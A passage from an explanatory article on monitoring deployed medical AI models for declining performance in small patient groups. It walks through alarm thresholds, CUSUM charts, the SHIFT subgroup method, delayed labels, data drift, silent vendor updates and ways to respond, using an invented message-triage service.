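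Some organisations have no baseline. Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' views at three workshops that the US standards institute NIST held in 2025, with over 250 participants. Attendees asked whether anyone had established a baseline and how large a deviation should trigger a review. The workshops gathered opinions, so they do not show how common each problem is.

### How often to test

More frequent testing finds a large decline sooner but leaves fewer cases for each test. In a week, the service would get about seven urgent messages from the group, too few to reveal much. Waiting a quarter would give it 90, but the model could miss 27 extra urgent messages in that time.

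Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the service tested 12 groups every month at the 5% level, it would run 144 tests a year and could expect about seven false alarms even if nothing were wrong. Repeated tests on accumulating data overlap, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. In simulations for *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, testing ten times at the 5% level raised the chance of at least one false alarm to 21%. Testing at the 0.5% level each time lowered it to 3%.

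Dividing the 5% this way requires knowing the number of looks, but monitoring has no planned end. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) instead proposes limiting the chance of a false alarm within a moving window, such as any 12 months. The betting method for audits, which allows any number of looks, is another option.

Raising an alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a system for checking clinical risk models by subgroup, tested several alarm thresholds in 48 simulated runs. Doubling the threshold increased the average time between false alarms from 10 monitoring periods to 52. But the system detected 38 declines instead of 41, and the average detection delay rose from 1.5 periods to 2.9. About 3,400 patients received scores from a degraded model before the alarm, up from 1,800. The paper recommends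 no default threshold because the right one depends on how many false alarms a service can tolerate.

Small declines that persist call for a method that adds up evidence over time. Dolin and colleagues describe the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which factories have used since the 1950s. For the invented group, it could keep a running total of misses above a reference level:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + m_t - 4.5)$$

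Here $m_t$ is the number of misses in month $t$. The reference level of 4.5 is halfway between the 3 misses expected at 90% sensitivity and the 6 expected at 80%. If the alarm sounds when the total passes 5, six months might go like this:

| Month | Misses out of 30 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 7.0 |

The alarm sounds in month 6, although no single month had the 8 misses needed for the simpler alarm.

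### Finding where a model declined, and why

These alarms work only for groups that the service has named, and they do not identify the cause of a decline. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT that addresses both problems by comparing labelled cases from two periods or places.

The user chooses the smallest subgroup worth detecting and the largest tolerable decline in performance. SHIFT splits the cases into two parts. It trains models on one part to predict the deployed model's error rate on each kind of input, both earlier and now, and uses them to pick a subgroup where performance seems to have declined. It then tests that subgroup on the other part, because a search can find subgroups that look bad only by chance.

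SHIFT does this separately for covariate shift (changed inputs) and outcome shift (changed outcomes for the same inputs). Let $Z_0(x)$ be the model's error rate on input $x$ in the earlier data and $Z_1(x)$ its error rate on the same input in the later data. If $E_0$ and $E_1$ are averages over the subgroup's earlier and later inputs, the rise in its error rate is

$$\underbrace{E_1[Z_0] - E_0[Z_0]}_{\text{changed inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{E_1[Z_1] - E_1[Z_0]}_{\text{changed outcomes}}$$

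Suppose the invented model was wrong about 4% of a group's clear messages and 20% of its vague ones, and that a quarter of the messages were vague. Its overall error rate for the group was then 8%. Half of the messages are now vague, which alone would raise the rate to 12%. A new illness has also made urgent many vague complaints that used to be harmless, so the model is now wrong about 36% of vague messages, and its overall error rate is 20%. Changed inputs account for 4 points of the rise and changed outcomes for 8.

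If either test finds an unacceptable decline, SHIFT looks for the variables responsible. For each candidate, such as age or income, it tests whether a change in that variable alone could explain the decline in every subgroup. A variable remains a possible explanation until the data rule it out. With little data, many irrelevant variables will remain, and a person has to check them.

In one simulation, changing the outcomes for about 8% of cases lowered overall accuracy by only half a point. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of runs, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests for changes in data. In a second simulation, which changed the inputs instead, SHIFT detected the change in 94% of runs, compared with 46% for the better of the other two tests.

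The researchers also tested SHIFT on a model that predicts which heart failure patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. When they moved the model from an academic hospital to one that serves patients regardless of their ability to pay, accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall. SHIFT's test for changed inputs found a subgroup with 42% of the patients in which accuracy fell by 15.4 points. It pointed to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records in different ways. After the researchers corrected this data error, without retraining the model, the fall due to changed inputs was no longer significant.

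That experiment compared two hospitals rather than two periods, and the subgroup was large. With the 5% minimum size that Singh and colleagues used, SHIFT would ignore a group that sends 3% of the messages. Their experiments also counted all errors equally. Only a tenth of the invented group's messages are urgent, so a 30-point fall in sensitivity lowers its accuracy by 3 points, which is within a 5-point tolerance. The service would need to give missed urgent messages more weight and should keep a separate alarm for each small group already of concern.

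### Late, missing and selective labels

Labels often arrive late. If the service uses hospital records to identify which messages were urgent, and those records take two months to arrive, even an alarm based on the first month's data will come three months after the decline began. By then, the model will have missed about 27 extra urgent messages.

The first labels to arrive may also be unrepresentative. Suppose hospital admissions appear in the records within a week and clinic diagnoses take a month. After one week, most of the labelled cases would be patients who got worse, some because the model missed their messages, so sensitivity would look too low. The service can avoid this by scoring only messages old enough for nearly all their labels to have arrived.

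Acting on the model's output can change the labels. In an example from Dolin and colleagues, extra care prevents a patient's readmission, so the patient then looks low-risk in the data. If the invented service counted a message as urgent only when the sender later went to hospital, each emergency its nurses averted would look like a false alarm. A nurse's judgement of the message itself would be a better label here.

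When true labels are scarce, a team can use substitutes such as billing codes, laboratory results, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. These are easy to obtain, but they can change for reasons unrelated to the model or the patients. If a hospital revised its billing codes, for example, the model's measured performance could fall overnight. Having experts label a small random sample each month would help reveal when a substitute has changed in this way.

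Sometimes the labels are available but nobody knows which group the cases belong to. *Real-World Validation of PinPoint Blood Tests in the NHS* evaluated a model that estimates cancer risk for patients urgently referred by British family doctors. Ethnicity was missing for so many patients that the researchers could draw no conclusions about it. They had results for each type of suspected cancer, however, and interim checks found reduced performance for four types. The way the model handled missing values in its training data caused the problem, and the developers corrected it in the next version.

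### What signals without labels can show

A team can also monitor things that don't require labels, such as the inputs or how often the model flags a case. In the invented group, the decline would lower the number of flagged messages from about 41 a month to 32. That number typically varies by about 6 by chance, so the drop would not stand out. A month with fewer seriously ill people could also produce the same drop.

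Changes in the inputs, known as data drift, can be large without harming the model. In *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) analysed the notes from 2.57 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain between 2014 and 2025. They trained models to predict from the notes whether someone's life was in immediate danger, a task much like the invented service's. The text changed abruptly at the end of 2014, when the emergency service adopted new protocols and a new storage system. Models trained only on the earliest records did worst on later calls.

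The text changed again in March 2020, but the models did unusually well on calls from that year. The researchers think lockdown made the predictions easier by leaving fewer kinds of emergency. A drift alarm would have detected both changes, but the second did not harm performance. The researchers also found that the notes varied with the seasons, so a service that compares January with July may get an alarm every year.

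Drift alarms are especially unreliable for small groups. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several common detectors daily for 30 days on data that had not drifted. The population stability index raised false alarms nearly every day when it had fewer than 200 cases. Another detector rarely gave false alarms but also missed almost all real drift at that size. Older Vietnamese speakers send the invented service only about ten messages a day, far fewer than 200.

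Some methods try to estimate errors from the model's own outputs. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an alarm based on such estimates that limits the chance of a false alarm, although this can delay detection. Such guarantees depend on assumptions about how the outputs relate to real errors. If a new illness makes familiar complaints urgent, for example, the model's errors can increase without any change in the text or in its confidence. A warning from unlabeled data is a good reason to label more cases, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model still works.

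### When the model itself changes

A supplier can change a model without changing its name, and the customer may not notice. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of AI for finding tuberculosis on chest X-rays, describes a comparison of two versions of Lunit's software. The median score rose from 0.35 in the old version to 0.61 in the new one. Keeping the old threshold would have reduced specificity from 45.8% to 23.1% and sent another 227 of every 1,000 people without tuberculosis for further tests. A new threshold restored the intended sensitivity of 90%, but with it the new version's specificity was not significantly better than the old one's.

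*Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* recommends evaluating each new version as if it were a new product. Both new versions it tested did better than their predecessors, but the review found that such gains did not eliminate poor performance in people with a history of tuberculosis.

An update may improve performance on only some cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, the share was 44.5%, down from 45.0%. Improvement would have been most valuable for interval cancers because screening had missed them.

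Updates can also make a subgroup worse. Singh and colleagues measured this in a retraining experiment, not a supplier's release. They took a model trained on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, and used it in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7 points lower. They then tried three ways of updating it with Louisiana data, including these two:

| Model | AUROC for everyone | For the subgroup the original served badly | For another subgroup |
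|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 | Not reported |
| Retrained for everyone | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Updated only for the affected subgroup | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

These scores are percentages, so 50 is chance. Retraining for everyone raised the average and helped the subgroup that needed it, but on another subgroup the retrained model did worse than the original and scored below chance. That subgroup was small, with confidence intervals of 25 to 59 for the retrained model and 47 to 84 for the targeted update, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

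Negative flips are cases that an old version of a model gets right and a new one gets wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that they can include cases on which the model was very confident. They are also hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates across four families of open-weight language models. The old model's uncertainty did not fully explain which answers flipped, and no single warning sign worked best for every task.

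The safest check is therefore to run both versions on the same saved messages. Suppose a new version of the invented model catches 25 urgent messages that the old one missed, and misses 15 that the old one caught. Over 1,000 urgent messages, sensitivity rises from 92% to 93%. But if 9 of the 15 came from older Vietnamese speakers and none of the 25 did, sensitivity for that group falls from 90% to 60%. If each change were equally likely to help or harm the group, all nine would go the same way only about once in 256 times.

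Running the saved messages every day would also expose a silent update without any new labels. Some models give different answers to the same input even when nobody has changed them, so the service first has to measure how much the answers normally vary. The saved set must stay secret from the supplier, who could otherwise train on it. The set cannot reveal changes in the patients, because its messages never change.

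A change in equipment can worsen performance after release, just as a new model can. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested models for diagnosing breast cancer on scans processed with old and new versions of the scanner's software. Two of the models did better with the new version and one did worse.

Practitioners at the NIST workshops said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before use. They also said they knew little about who uses their systems, such as whether they are children, doctors or people caring for the elderly. A team without that information can compare two versions overall but not for each kind of user.

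### Responding to a decline

The right response depends on the cause, but the service may have to protect patients before it knows what the cause is. The quickest step is to stop using the model for the affected group. This prevents further mistakes by the model, but urgent messages then wait in the same queue as routine ones unless someone sorts them. The service should keep running the model on these messages in the background, because otherwise it will have no evidence for deciding when to use the model again.

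Having a nurse read every message from the group is safer. At two minutes each, 300 messages a month would take ten hours, and the nurse has to speak Vietnamese. The nurse should read them without seeing the model's output, since people who rely on a model tend to repeat its mistakes.

Lowering the threshold takes effect immediately and needs no new training. Suppose a lower threshold raises the group's sensitivity from 60% to 85% and its false positive rate from 5% to 20%. Staff would get about 40 more false alarms a month if the service applied it only to this group, and 1,350 more if it applied it to everyone with a similar effect on false positives. However, a separate threshold requires the service to know each sender's age and language, and treating groups differently may raise legal questions. Threshold changes are also easy to undo under pressure. British police chiefs reversed one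 when officers complained of fewer leads.

Retraining can fix a lasting change in patients or illnesses, but it needs new labelled cases and can harm other groups, as in the insurance experiment. It is also slow, and Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that problems in a live system usually need fixing sooner than full retraining allows. Some models retrain continuously to avoid this delay. Dolin and colleagues warn that these models can adapt to random fluctuations, lose accuracy unnoticed and leave no stable version to test.

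Rolling back to the previous version works well after a bad update, if the supplier still offers that version. Rolling back also brings back any faults the update had fixed, such as the PinPoint model's handling of missing values. It doesn't fix a decline that began outside the model, as in the invented case, where the service should instead restore the old transcription software.

Someone also needs the authority to act. An attendee at the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The service can name a person for each alarm in advance and decide what happens if that person does not respond within, say, two days.

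### When to reopen the coverage audit

Monitoring covers the categories on the list, so the service has to revisit the list when its circumstances change. Practitioners have not agreed on what should trigger this. Rao and colleagues list both the timing of monitoring and the events that should prompt a new evaluation as open questions. For the invented service, these events would be good reasons:

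| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new language or script | Add it to the list, with its combinations of age and channel, and sort its messages by hand until there are enough cases |
| A new clinic or district | Compare its patients with those in the test, and score it separately |
| A new device, app or transcription software | Collect fresh messages, because saved transcripts bypass the new equipment |
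| A new use, such as sorting prescription requests | List new hazards, and set new labels and minimum scores |
| A new model version, prompt or threshold | Rerun the saved messages for every group, and mark the old results as outdated |
| New medical guidelines | Check whether the labels on saved messages are still correct |

The service can ask for advance notice of model updates in its contract with the supplier. It could also arrange for managers to tell the monitoring team when they plan to open a clinic or buy software. Otherwise, the team might learn of a change only from its effects.

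Some changes are too gradual to have an obvious starting date. A neighbourhood's population can shift over several years, and patients may start asking the model's app about things nobody planned for. The service could therefore compare a random sample of each month's messages with its coverage record, and reopen the audit when the share in under-covered categories passes a set limit. Reopening the audit on a fixed date each year as well would catch changes this comparison misses, including groups that have stopped writing to the service.
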